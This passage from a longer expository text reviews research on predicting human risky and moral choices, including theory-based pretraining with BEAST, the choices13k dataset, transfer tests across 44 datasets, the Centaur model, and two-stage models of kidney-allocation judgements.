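A theory can also train a learner before it sees any human choices. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 new problems like those of the 2015 competition and calculated how often BEAST's simulated people would choose each gamble.
2. They trained a neural network to reproduce these shares from the basic facts of each problem, such as its payoffs and probabilities.
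3. They continued the training on human choices, in very small steps, so that the network could correct BEAST's errors without forgetting the rest.

BEAST serves as a soft prior here because the network starts as an approximate copy of it. For the 2018 competition, they repeated the process with a newer version of BEAST and 85,000 problems. The table shows the MSE × 100 on the competitions' test problems.

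| Learner | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 7.39 | |
| Plain random forest | 6.13 | |
| Neural network with features based on BEAST | 1.81 | |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The 2015 training set had only 90 problems. A plain network trained on these alone had a typical error of 27 percentage points, compared with 7 for the pretrained network.

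The lead over the competition winners is less certain. Entrants had to submit their predictions before they saw the test answers, whereas the 2015 answers were already public when Bourgin and colleagues did their work. They also tried about 20,000 network settings, and warn that researchers can tune their methods to a published test set without intending to. When they drew samples of 210 problems from a larger dataset, BEAST's error varied considerably from sample to sample.

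They had collected that larger dataset, choices13k, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. It has 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on different amounts of the rest.

| Training problems (approximate) | Reduction in MSE × 100 due to pretraining |
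|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 10,400 | 0.002 |

When trained on about 100 problems, the network had an error of 1.6 with pretraining and 3.9 without. When trained on all 10,400, it had errors of 0.945 and 0.947, respectively. The pretrained network reached an error of 1.38 with only about 400 problems, slightly better than the 1.41 of a random forest trained on all 10,400.

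Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the observed shares are estimates. If 16 people each choose five times and the true share is 50 percent, the expected squared error of the observed share, times 100, is between 0.3 and 1.6, depending on how consistently each person chooses. An error of 0.95 may therefore be close to the lowest possible, in which case any two good learners would have about the same error.

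The data savings from pretraining also leave out the data used to develop the theory. BEAST's developers fitted its parameters to the 2015 training problems and could draw on decades of earlier experiments. Jamieson and Nowak's map of items similarly required information that their count of comparisons leaves out.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used choices13k to test which assumptions a learner should keep. They analysed 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave feedback, and trained a series of neural models that assumed less and less:

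- "Neural expected utility" learns the shape of the utility function from data but still weights each utility by its probability and adds up the results.
- "Neural prospect theory" also learns how people transform the probabilities.
- A "value-based" network can calculate a gamble's value from its payoffs and probabilities in any way, but it cannot take the other gamble into account.
- A "context-dependent" network takes both gambles as input and predicts the choice directly.

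All of these models except the context-dependent network use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn values into choice probabilities. The value-based network therefore has the same form as the standard reward model for language models, except that it scores gambles instead of answers. Allowing the value of one gamble to depend on the other gave the largest improvement in the series.

The table shows how often each model favoured the gamble that most people chose, in problems it was not trained on. It also includes a more structured model that Peterson and colleagues designed afterwards.

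| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

Each test set had about 1,000 problems, so the whole range amounts to about 34 problems. The differences are modest, but each figure is an average over many splits of the data, and the differences in MSE were in the same direction.

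To find out what the unconstrained network had learned, the team let the value of a payoff depend on other payoffs. Predictions barely improved when it depended only on those in the same gamble, but improved markedly when it depended on the payoffs in both gambles.

Many of the problems that prospect theory predicted badly contained a dominated gamble. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff, and a better chance of reaching some payoff. For example, $10 for sure dominates $9 for sure, and nearly everyone can see this. People may be much less certain when they choose between $10 for sure and a complicated gamble that they value at $9. A model that gives each option one number and applies the Bradley–Terry formula has to predict that the same share of people will choose the $10 in both cases.

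The mixture of theories builds in this pattern. If one gamble dominates the other, the model predicts a fixed share learned from the data. Otherwise it blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions set by small networks that take both gambles as input. After training, one utility function treated gains and losses alike, and the other gave losses more weight. One weighting function left probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerated small ones. Compared with the unconstrained network, the model needed less data and had a slightly lower MSE, but it was also slightly less accurate.

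That saving is partly due to hindsight, because the team chose the mixture's structure after studying where the unconstrained network beat prospect theory. The design therefore already relied on data from thousands of problems. However, the team replicated their main findings with 1,000 problems and a new group of participants.

### Why cumulative prospect theory lost its lead

Cumulative prospect theory predicted choices better than original prospect theory with small amounts of data, similar to those in earlier experiments, but slightly worse with more data. The two theories differ in how they weight probabilities, and the original can assign a dominated gamble a higher value than the gamble that dominates it.

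Suppose a person treats a 5 percent chance as 10 percent and a 10 percent chance as 15 percent, and values money in proportion to its amount. Gamble A offers a 10 percent chance of $100. Gamble B offers a 5 percent chance of $100 and a 5 percent chance of $99, so A dominates B. Under the original theory, A is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to this person and B is worth 0.10 × 100 + 0.10 × 99 = 19.9. The theory predicts that the person will prefer B only because B splits the same total chance into two parts, each of which gets an exaggerated weight.

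The cumulative version transforms the chance of winning at least a given amount. The chance of winning at least $99 in gamble B is 10 percent, which gets a weight of 0.15. Of this, 0.10 goes to the $100 and 0.05 to the $99. B's value is 0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 99 = 14.95, slightly less than A's. No matter how the learner fits the functions, this version never values a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it.

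The best model changed as the amount of data grew, which fits the trade-off between bias and variance. The restriction helped when data were scarce, but with about 9,000 problems it mostly excluded patterns that improve predictions. The same thing happened with other theories. BEAST outperformed all the other models with small amounts of data but fell behind the unconstrained network with more. The learned utility function outperformed every formula that theorists had proposed, but only when it had enough data, and a quarter of the dataset was enough.

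### Noise in choices13k

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) question whether choices13k reflects how people choose in general. They pretrained two networks on BEAST, then trained one on the 2015 laboratory data and the other on choices13k, and tested each on both datasets. The table shows the MSE × 100 on test problems.

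| Network trained on | 2015 laboratory data | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| 2015 laboratory data, with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |

Each network did much worse on the dataset it wasn't trained on. Their predictions differed most when one gamble was clearly better, and in those cases the network trained on choices13k stayed closer to 50–50.

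Choices in the laboratory data and choices13k differed on problems where one gamble dominated the other. In 95 percent of these problems, between 84 and 100 percent of the laboratory participants chose the better gamble. The corresponding range for the online participants in choices13k was 62 to 97 percent. Since hardly anyone has a reason to want the worse gamble, the researchers suspected that the online participants were making more random choices.

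To test this, they took the network trained on laboratory data and added two kinds of noise to its predictions. The model assumes that a fixed fraction of people, g, guess, choosing each gamble with a 50 percent chance. For everyone else, it multiplies the logarithm of the odds predicted by the network by a factor f below 1, which moves the prediction towards 50 percent. The best fit to choices13k had g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. If the original network predicts that 90 percent of people choose gamble A, multiplying by f reduces this to 80 percent, and including the people who guess reduces it to about 72 percent.

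These two numbers lowered the error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, closing about 70 percent of the gap to the network trained on choices13k itself. The added noise made predictions for the laboratory data much worse, as we would expect if the laboratory participants were more careful.

The result strongly suggests that people's choices in choices13k were noisier, but it does not establish that 28 percent of them guessed. The dataset gives only the share of choices for each gamble, so it cannot show whether a few people guessed all the time or many people guessed occasionally. The studies also differed in payments and number of blocks. Thomas and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether online workers are less attentive than laboratory participants.

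Given this criticism, the unconstrained network probably learned, in part, how often these participants answered carelessly. If a quarter of people guess, the expected share choosing any gamble cannot exceed 87.5 percent, however good the gamble is. The Bradley–Terry formula has no such ceiling, so a value-based network can only approximate the ceiling, whereas a context-dependent network can learn it. Some of the improvement from abandoning utility may therefore have come from fitting the noise. But guessing moves shares towards 50 percent without changing which gamble the majority chooses, so it does not easily explain why the unconstrained network was also better at predicting the majority's choice.

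These results make pretraining look somewhat better. BEAST had an MSE × 100 of 0.98 on the 2015 test problems but 2.53 on those of choices13k. So in the choices13k experiments, the network started from a theory that described laboratory participants much better than the people it had to predict, and pretraining still helped when data were scarce. When Thomas and colleagues rebuilt the network, pretraining helped even with all the data, reducing the error from 1.30 to 1.00. But their version without pretraining did worse than the original, so they may not have trained it as well.

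### Newer models

The 2021 results suggested that flexible networks overtake psychological theories once there is enough data. In November 2025, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, including Peterson and Bourgin, reported a different result in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. Their model, BEAST-GB, combines BEAST with gradient boosting, the type of decision-tree learner that won the 2018 competition. On two large datasets, it predicted choices more accurately than both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. This suggests that a flexible learner can benefit from a theory's predictions even when data are plentiful, although it does not restore BEAST's lead as a theory on its own.

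Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, compared BEAST-GB with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. They trained both on 935 problems from choices13k that had no feedback or hidden probabilities. On 104 test problems, BEAST-GB had an MSE × 100 of 0.94 and GPT-4o had 1.04, and both predicted the majority's choice 89 percent of the time. The difference in error is small for so few problems, and a newer language model might close it.

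In a second dataset of 1,000 problems, people saw only verbal descriptions of the options, without numbers. For example, one description listed consistency as an option's strength and the lack of surprisingly high rewards as its weakness. The table shows the MSE × 100 on 100 test problems.

| Learner | MSE × 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on verbal problems | 1.21 |
| The same, plus human choices between numerical gambles | 1.10 |
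| The same, plus 20,000 numerical gambles labelled by BEAST | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o playing the participants, with no assigned personality | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o playing participants with personalities based on BEAST | 2.20 |
| Features based on BEAST, which a language model extracted from the text | 3.95 |

BEAST did not help in any of these forms. Its assumptions concern payoffs and probabilities, which people could not see. A description that stresses an option's drawbacks may also lead people to imagine numbers quite different from the true ones. Marantz and Plonsky point out that another theory, or a better translation of BEAST into words, might still help. GPT-4o also had prior assumptions from its pretraining.

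*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used an automatic search for human-readable formulas on choices13k and rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory predicted the majority's choice 82.4 percent of the time, about the same as neural prospect theory at 82.33 percent. A short formula can therefore predict about as well as a neural network when both have the structure of prospect theory, though both were less accurate than the context-dependent network, at 84.81 percent.

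Language models can produce explanations along with predictions. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a small language model to reason in words about the choices13k problems. The model's reasoning mentioned expected value in 6,495 cases, risk aversion in 5,210 and loss aversion in 1,676. This is weak support for those concepts, because the model's pretraining data probably included text about them.

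### Shares of choices and individual people

Most of these results concern the average behaviour of many people. If 60 percent of choices go to gamble A, 60 percent of people may always choose A, or everyone may choose A 60 percent of the time. A learner that predicts the share perfectly cannot distinguish these cases, which imply very different predictions about any one person.

Pooling choices across people also limits what the experiments show about utility. Suppose that a third of people rank three gambles in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of people then choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. No single utility function can produce this cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent. The context-dependent network's success at predicting shares of choices therefore does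 not show that individuals lack a utility function. However, Peterson and colleagues report similar results when they evaluated their models on individual participants, which makes it less likely that pooling fully explains the network's success.

Individual choices may follow simpler rules than the averages suggest. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how far a library of choice rules could compress each person's decisions. For nearly half of the people, the choices could be compressed more than BEAST could explain.

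Few applications have enough data on one person to learn such rules. *OptScientist* (2026) runs another formula search on the individual records from the 2018 competition, which contain roughly 750 choices per person. Participants in choices13k faced 20 problems each, close to the median of 19 comparisons per person in PRISM. To predict individuals from so little data, Peterson and colleagues started with the mixture of theories they had fitted to everyone and adjusted its parameters to some of each person's choices. The average MSE × 100 on that person's other choices was 5.8, compared with 6.3 when they did the same with prospect theory. Both errors are several times larger than the errors in predicting shares of choices, partly because a few choices by one person are much noisier than an average over many people.

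## Tests on new questions and new groups of people

Most of the tests so far drew their training and test data from the same source. Once a learner is in use, the questions or the people may change. Suppose a company asks customers in Germany what they would pay for lottery tickets with prizes of $10 to $20. It might then want to predict what customers in Japan would pay for the same tickets, or what its German customers would pay for tickets with prizes of $200. Statisticians call the change of country model shift, because the same questions get different answers, and the change of prizes covariate shift, because the questions differ. Both can happen at once, as when a network trained on the choices of laboratory participants has to predict the noisier choices in choices13k.

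Built-in structure should help mainly with new questions. The German answers contain no information about how Japanese customers differ, so when Japanese customers are asked about the same tickets, no learner can do better than predict the German averages. A flexible learner can do that as well as a theory if it has enough answers per ticket. But to predict the value of a $200 ticket, a learner needs a rule that relates it to the cheaper ones.

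### Moving between 44 datasets

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of change on 44 datasets from 14 papers. Each dataset comes from a different group of participants, and 30 of the datasets come from a single study run in 30 countries. The smallest dataset has 72 answers, and the average dataset has about 2,750.

Each answer in the study is a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person values as much as a lottery with two possible prizes, rather than a pairwise choice. Someone who values a 50 percent chance of $10 at $3 would prefer the lottery to any smaller sure sum and turn it down for any larger one. One answer therefore gives as much information as many comparisons, so the study cannot show how many comparisons each learner would need, but it does show how well each learner predicts new cases.

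Andrews and colleagues compared four learners:

- expected utility theory, with one adjustable number for the curvature of the utility function
- cumulative prospect theory, with two numbers for the value of gains and losses and two for the weighting of probabilities
- a random forest
- kernel regression, which bases its prediction for a lottery on the answers for similar lotteries.

They first trained and tested each learner on separate parts of the same dataset. The two flexible learners each beat both theories in 38 of the 44 datasets, though not by much. On average, cumulative prospect theory's error was 6 percent higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21 percent higher.

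They then trained each learner on one dataset and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 combinations, and measured the transfer error in three ways. The raw error is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and stated values, in dollars. It is large whenever a dataset is hard to predict, for instance because its participants disagree. The "transfer shortfall" corrects for this by dividing the raw error by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the test dataset itself. The "transfer deterioration" divides the raw error by the error of the same model fitted to the test dataset, which shows how much higher the error is without retraining.

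The table shows the range of each measure after removing the lowest and highest 5 percent. If a new dataset comes from the same pool of possible studies as the 44, the error of a transfer to it has at least a 0.9 × 43/45 = 86 percent chance of falling in this range.

| Learner | Raw error (dollars) | Shortfall | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
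| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends are nearly equal, but the upper ends for raw error are about twice as high for the flexible learners. The theories' main advantage is therefore that they avoid very large errors. The random forest had a lower error than cumulative prospect theory in about 35 percent of the combinations, but rarely by much, and at worst its error was 32.8 times as large. Expected utility, the least accurate of the four within a dataset, had the lowest upper limits for shortfall and deterioration.

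The flexible learners also transferred worse when Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 papers as one dataset. This check matters because one study supplied most of the 44 original datasets. Training on three datasets at a time instead of one narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Extrapolation or overfitting

An obvious explanation is that flexible learners overfit by learning quirks of one group that do not hold for another. For example, some people avoid particular digits out of superstition, and in neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents, homes whose address ends in 4 sell at a discount. Unlike either theory, a random forest could learn that a group undervalues lotteries with a 4 in the prize, and it would then make the same adjustment for a group without that superstition.

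If this were the main problem, it would also appear when different groups value the same lotteries. Andrews and colleagues checked this with the 30-country study, in which 29 groups valued the same 28 lotteries and one valued only 24 of them. When they moved the four learners from country to country, the learners' ranges of raw error were indistinguishable, and the learners differed much less than before on the two relative measures.

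They then rearranged the same data so that only the questions differed between training and testing. They pooled the answers from all the countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as its own dataset, so a learner trained on one lottery had to predict the value of another. The theories' advantage was even larger than in the original test.

An example from Andrews and colleagues shows how built-in structure can help with a new question but not with a new group of people. Two learners are trained on a single fact, that people value a 50 percent chance of $10 at $3. They then predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. Expected utility theory, with its curvature fitted to the first lottery, comes within about 20 cents of the right answer. A decision tree has no data for distinguishing between lotteries,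 so it predicts $3 again, even though the new lottery never pays less than $10. But if a second group valued the original lottery at $4, both learners would still predict $3 and be wrong by $1.

The test with single lotteries is extreme because a random forest trained on one lottery can only predict a constant. However, the theories also did better when the learners trained on three or five lotteries.

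Another analysis supports the same explanation. Andrews and colleagues tried to predict how much worse the random forest would do than cumulative prospect theory, using a description of the training and test lotteries but not people's answers. Their predictions had 70 percent less squared error than always guessing the average. The most useful single predictor was whether the prizes varied in the training data. When the models were trained on one of the three datasets where prizes did not vary, the random forest's error was on average 5.47 times that of cumulative prospect theory. When they were trained on any other dataset, it was on average 1.43 times as large.

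This also suggests that the main result depends heavily on a few datasets. Those three account for 129 of the 1,892 combinations, or nearly 7 percent, while the upper ends of the ranges in the table depend on the worst 5 percent. A ratio of 1.43 still favours the theory, but by much less than the upper ends of those ranges do.

The flexible learners tested may also have been weak versions of their methods. Both used default settings, because tuning them on part of the training dataset made transfer worse. Kernel regression computed the similarity of two lotteries as exp(−distance²/3). If the prizes entered this formula in dollars, two lotteries whose top prizes differ by $5 would have a similarity of at most 0.0002, and the method would predict a value near zero for any lottery far from those in its data. A neural network pretrained on a theory might have done much better, but Andrews and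 colleagues left such hybrids to future work.

### How much a theory rules out

A theory can fit its data well because it describes a real regularity or because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Suppose a theory with no adjustable parameters predicts which of two lotteries people will value more, and is right for ten pairs out of ten. Random guesses would achieve this once in 1,024 attempts, so the result is strong evidence for the theory. A second theory has enough adjustable parameters to produce any pattern of ten answers. After fitting, it also matches all ten, but it would have matched the opposite answers equally well, so its success is no evidence that people behave as it describes.

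Most theories fall between these extremes. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure where a theory falls by fitting it to invented data:

restrictiveness = average misfit of the theory to invented data / average misfit of a simple baseline to the same data

A theory that can fit everything scores 0, and one that fits invented data no better than the baseline scores 1. The measure uses the size of the misfit because counting exact fits can mislead. For example, suppose two questions each have an answer between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second answer to be higher than the first. Another divides the possible pairs of answers into a fine checkerboard and allows only the black squares. Each rules out half of the possible pairs, but the first theory scores 0.30 and the second 0.02, because every pair the second rules out is close to one it allows.

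A restrictive theory is useful only if it fits real people, so Fudenberg and colleagues combine this measure with another, called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The lowest possible error is above zero because people give different answers to the same question. If the baseline has an error of 100, the theory 62, and the best possible prediction 60, the theory removes 38 of the 40 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 95 percent.

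They applied both measures to the values that 179 people gave to 25 lotteries. The baseline value of each lottery was its average payoff. Each invented value had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and improving a lottery had to raise its value.

| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

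The number of parameters in a theory gives little indication of how restrictive it is. Cumulative prospect theory has only three, yet it removed about 72 percent of the baseline's misfit to invented data, which no human had produced. It removed 95 percent on real data, which is clearly better but less impressive when compared with the 72 percent. Disappointment aversion assumes that people particularly dislike outcomes worse than the sum they would have accepted in place of the lottery. It removed 53 percent of the misfit to invented data but only 27 percent on real data, so it seems to rule out much of what people do.

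The same comparison can show which parameters are worth including. The parameter that bends the probability weights greatly improved the fit to real data while adding little flexibility. Another, which raises or lowers all the weights, added a lot of flexibility but improved the fit only slightly.

These results give another reason to doubt that overfitting explains the transfer results, since cumulative prospect theory is itself flexible when lotteries have only two prizes. Much of what the theory rules out on such lotteries violates at least one of the two conditions that the invented data had to meet, which suggests that enforcing these conditions is what the theory contributes when the lotteries change. The decision tree that valued a ticket at $3 when the ticket always paid at least $10 violated the first condition. A flexible learner with only these two conditions built in might therefore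 recover much of the theories' advantage.

### A prior from 160 experiments

Training on more varied data is another way to prepare a learner for new questions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) takes this much further. It presents Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B that was trained further to predict people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, describes each experiment in words and contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and slot machines with unknown payoffs.

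Centaur has no built-in theory of choice, but it starts from Llama, which acts as a strong soft prior. Binz and colleagues left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total, so Centaur depends heavily on what Llama had learned from text.

Centaur was tested on participants excluded from training, and then on experiments that were less and less like those in Psych-101. The table shows the log loss (lower is better).

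| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The log loss of 0.44 in the first row means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual response a probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychological models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had a psychological model to compare it with.

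But the comparison was not quite equal, because the psychological models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur received a record of everything the person had done earlier in the session. On choices13k, this record even let Centaur beat the estimated limit that the randomness of people's choices should place on any prediction. Some of its lead therefore probably comes from adapting to each person rather than from a better account of people in general.

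The other rows test new questions. The task in the second row has the same structure as one in Psych-101, but travellers in search of treasure ride magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the third, people choose among three sources of reward. Psych-101 had no three-option task of this kind, but it had some with more than three options. The psychological model took its parameters from a similar task with two options, and its log loss was not much better than the 1.10 of random guessing. The last row uses questions based on a law school admission test. Centaur did better than Llama on these, but typically gave the actual response a probability of only 19 percent.

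These results do not necessarily contradict those of Andrews and colleagues, who found that theories transferred better. Their random forest started with no knowledge of lotteries and was trained on one dataset, whereas Centaur started from a language model and was trained on millions of choices. The size of the language model also seems to matter. A version of Centaur built on an 8-billion-parameter model predicted well in experiments close to its training data but transferred less reliably.

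Centaur can also help researchers find a simpler model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them, and some experts were more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It proposed that people count the approvals and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure that adds a penalty for each parameter to the misfit (lower is better), while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did. People had often sided with a reliable expert even when the other product had more approvals. A formula that blends the two considerations scored 71.7, which shows that a very short formula can match a huge network once researchers know what to include. However,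 they chose its structure partly in hindsight, as with the mixture of theories for choices13k, and they fitted the formula to each person.

### What Centaur learned

Critics have mostly disputed what Centaur explains about the mind. The preprint *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Psych-101 is a valuable resource but rejects the suggestion that Centaur contributes to a unified theory of cognition. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, as the University of Bristol reported in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about each choice predicted people's response times well. Both findings may be right, because a model's uncertainty can predict human reaction times even if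 the model does not reproduce them.

Another critique, covered by Live Science, suggests that Centaur may only have become very good at memorising patterns. Memorised patterns are enough to predict new participants in a familiar experiment, because the model only has to repeat what earlier participants did. They could also explain Centaur's success with the magic carpets. They explain the gain in logical reasoning less well, although Centaur may have learned general habits there, such as how people tend to distribute their answers. Binz and colleagues checked whether Llama had memorised the experiments from its original training text and found no evidence that it had.

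Binz defended Centaur in *The New York Times* (2025) with a test based on simple games. The model predicted human players' moves with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35 percent, and people in the original study showed the same pattern. He argued that Centaur must therefore have learned something important about human cognition. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model trained on human behaviour should predict humans better than a player unlike anything in its data. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told the newspaper that the model was "pretty impressive" for handling so many kinds of task.

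Whether Centaur is a theory matters little for prediction alone. Centaur was trained on more than ten million choices, so its results do not show that a flexible learner needs few comparisons. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that most of those choices came from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, so they provide limited evidence about whether the results transfer to other populations.

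### A prior from invented tasks

A language model can also supply a prior without any records of human choices. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, start from the idea that people's expectations reflect the problems they meet in everyday life. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model invents realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they consume.
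2. It fills in example values for each problem. These are meant to be the true values, rather than human guesses.
3. A separate neural network practises on thousands of these problems, seeing a few examples of each and predicting the next. It learns which patterns are common and can then learn a new problem from a few examples without any change to its weights.

The third step is called meta-learning, and its result approximates Bayesian inference with the invented problems as the prior. For problems with one input and one output, about 75 percent of the roughly 10,000 invented relationships were straight lines, mostly rising. A network trained on them learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do.

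Jagadish and colleagues compared this network, which was trained on invented problems, with one trained on problems from a handwritten prior. Both predicted the curves that people drew through scatter plots. Within the range of the points, the network trained on invented problems had an MSE of 0.0171, 33 percent lower than the other network's 0.0256. Where people continued the curve beyond the points, its MSE was 0.0223, 47 percent lower than the other's 0.0424. The larger reduction outside the range fits the finding of Andrews and colleagues that structure matters most for extrapolation.

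The invented problems also provide some support for sparsity. In those that involved sorting items into categories, only a few features mattered much, as in real datasets. Jagadish and colleagues report that their approach predicted people's responses better than several established psychological models across 15 experiments on learning and decision-making.

It is less clear how to apply the method to preferences. The prior here describes which relationships are common in the world, and the language model could fill in the examples because each problem had a correct answer. A question about which of two phones someone would rather own has no correct answer, so a prior for tastes would have to come from what the language model has learned about people.

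## Models of one person's moral judgements

Researchers also use pairwise comparisons to learn moral judgements. In a typical study, a person decides which of two patients should get the only available kidney, or whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and the researchers fit a model to that person's answers. A hospital could use such a model for advice on similar decisions.

A theory of risky choice can start from a gamble's average payoff, but no agreed formula gives the moral value of two dependent children or ten extra years of life. The structure in a moral model therefore has to come from another source, such as people's own explanations or the answers of other people.

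### The rules people say they use

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, who chose between hypothetical kidney patients and explained their reasons. Ten applied a threshold or some other non-linear rule to a feature. Some, for example, cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Participants also simplified the task by ignoring some features or giving each patient points for favourable ones. Psychologists call such shortcuts heuristics. In tallying, the simplest form of point-counting, the patient who is better on more features wins.

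Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. Most existing models of moral judgement assume stable preferences and often a linear utility function. The participants' accounts are evidence against both assumptions, but they are weak evidence of how common each rule is, because there were only 20 interviews. People may also choose by intuition and think of a rule afterwards.

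### From axioms to a two-stage model

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model with room for such rules. In the first stage, an "editing rule" turns each feature of a patient into a score. In the second, the model adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals. They derive this form from five axioms:

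- **Complementarity.** Showing the two patients in the opposite order does not change the chance that each gets the kidney.
- **Weak transitivity.** The chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C together determine the chance of choosing A over C.
- **Codomain span.** For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another possible patient against whom the first would win with exactly that probability.
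- **Noninteractive compositionality.** If two changes affect different features of a patient, their separate effects on the choice determine their joint effect.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** This relaxes the fourth axiom by letting certain "context" features alter how the person treats the others.

The first three axioms imply that every patient has a utility u, and that

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B))

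where σ is an S-shaped function, such as the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. The fourth axiom makes utility a sum of separate effects:

u(A) = h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + … + h_d(a_d)

Here a₁ is patient A's value on the first feature and h₁ is the editing rule for that feature. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, each editing rule can depend on the context features.

Further assumptions produce simpler models. If every editing rule multiplies its feature by a fixed weight, the model is linear, and with a logistic σ it is logistic regression. If each rule only rises or only falls as its feature increases, the model is monotonic, so more of a feature can never switch from helping a patient to hurting them. For patients with four features that each take three values, the linear model has four free parameters, the additive model has eight, and a model in which one feature serves as context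 has 20.

The claim by Cousins and colleagues that their axioms are weaker than the classical ones is only partly true. Their "weak transitivity" is much stronger than the weak form that Shah and colleagues studied, which concerns only which option wins more often. Together, the three axioms imply that a utility function exists, so they rule out cycles and the four-car pattern. The codomain span axiom cannot hold literally in an experiment with 81 possible patients, because comparisons among 81 patients cannot produce every probability. The axioms help explain what the model assumes, but they do not establish that people choose this way.

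### Thresholds and tallies in simulated deciders

Cousins and colleagues tested whether the model could recover known heuristics by programming five simulated decision-makers with rules from the interviews. The first, DM1, gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life. It also gives each patient one point for having dependents and one for having waited more than six years. It then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in points and picks the patient the result favours.

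A linear model cannot reproduce the thresholds in this rule. Suppose that patients have zero, one or two dependents equally often. DM1 values these at 0, 1 and 1 points, but the best straight line rises by half a point per dependent. It therefore undervalues the first dependent and overvalues the second, each by half a point. The editing rules that the two-stage model learned for DM1 rise at the first dependent and after six years of waiting, much as they should.

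The two-stage model predicted 76 percent of DM1's choices, only slightly more than logistic regression, which predicted 74 percent. A decision tree predicted 68 percent. DM1's choices are too noisy for any model to do much better. DM1 picks a patient with a one-point lead only 84 percent of the time, and chooses at random when the points are equal.

Tallying causes a different problem. Suppose that three patients rank as follows, with 1 as the most favourable position.

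| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

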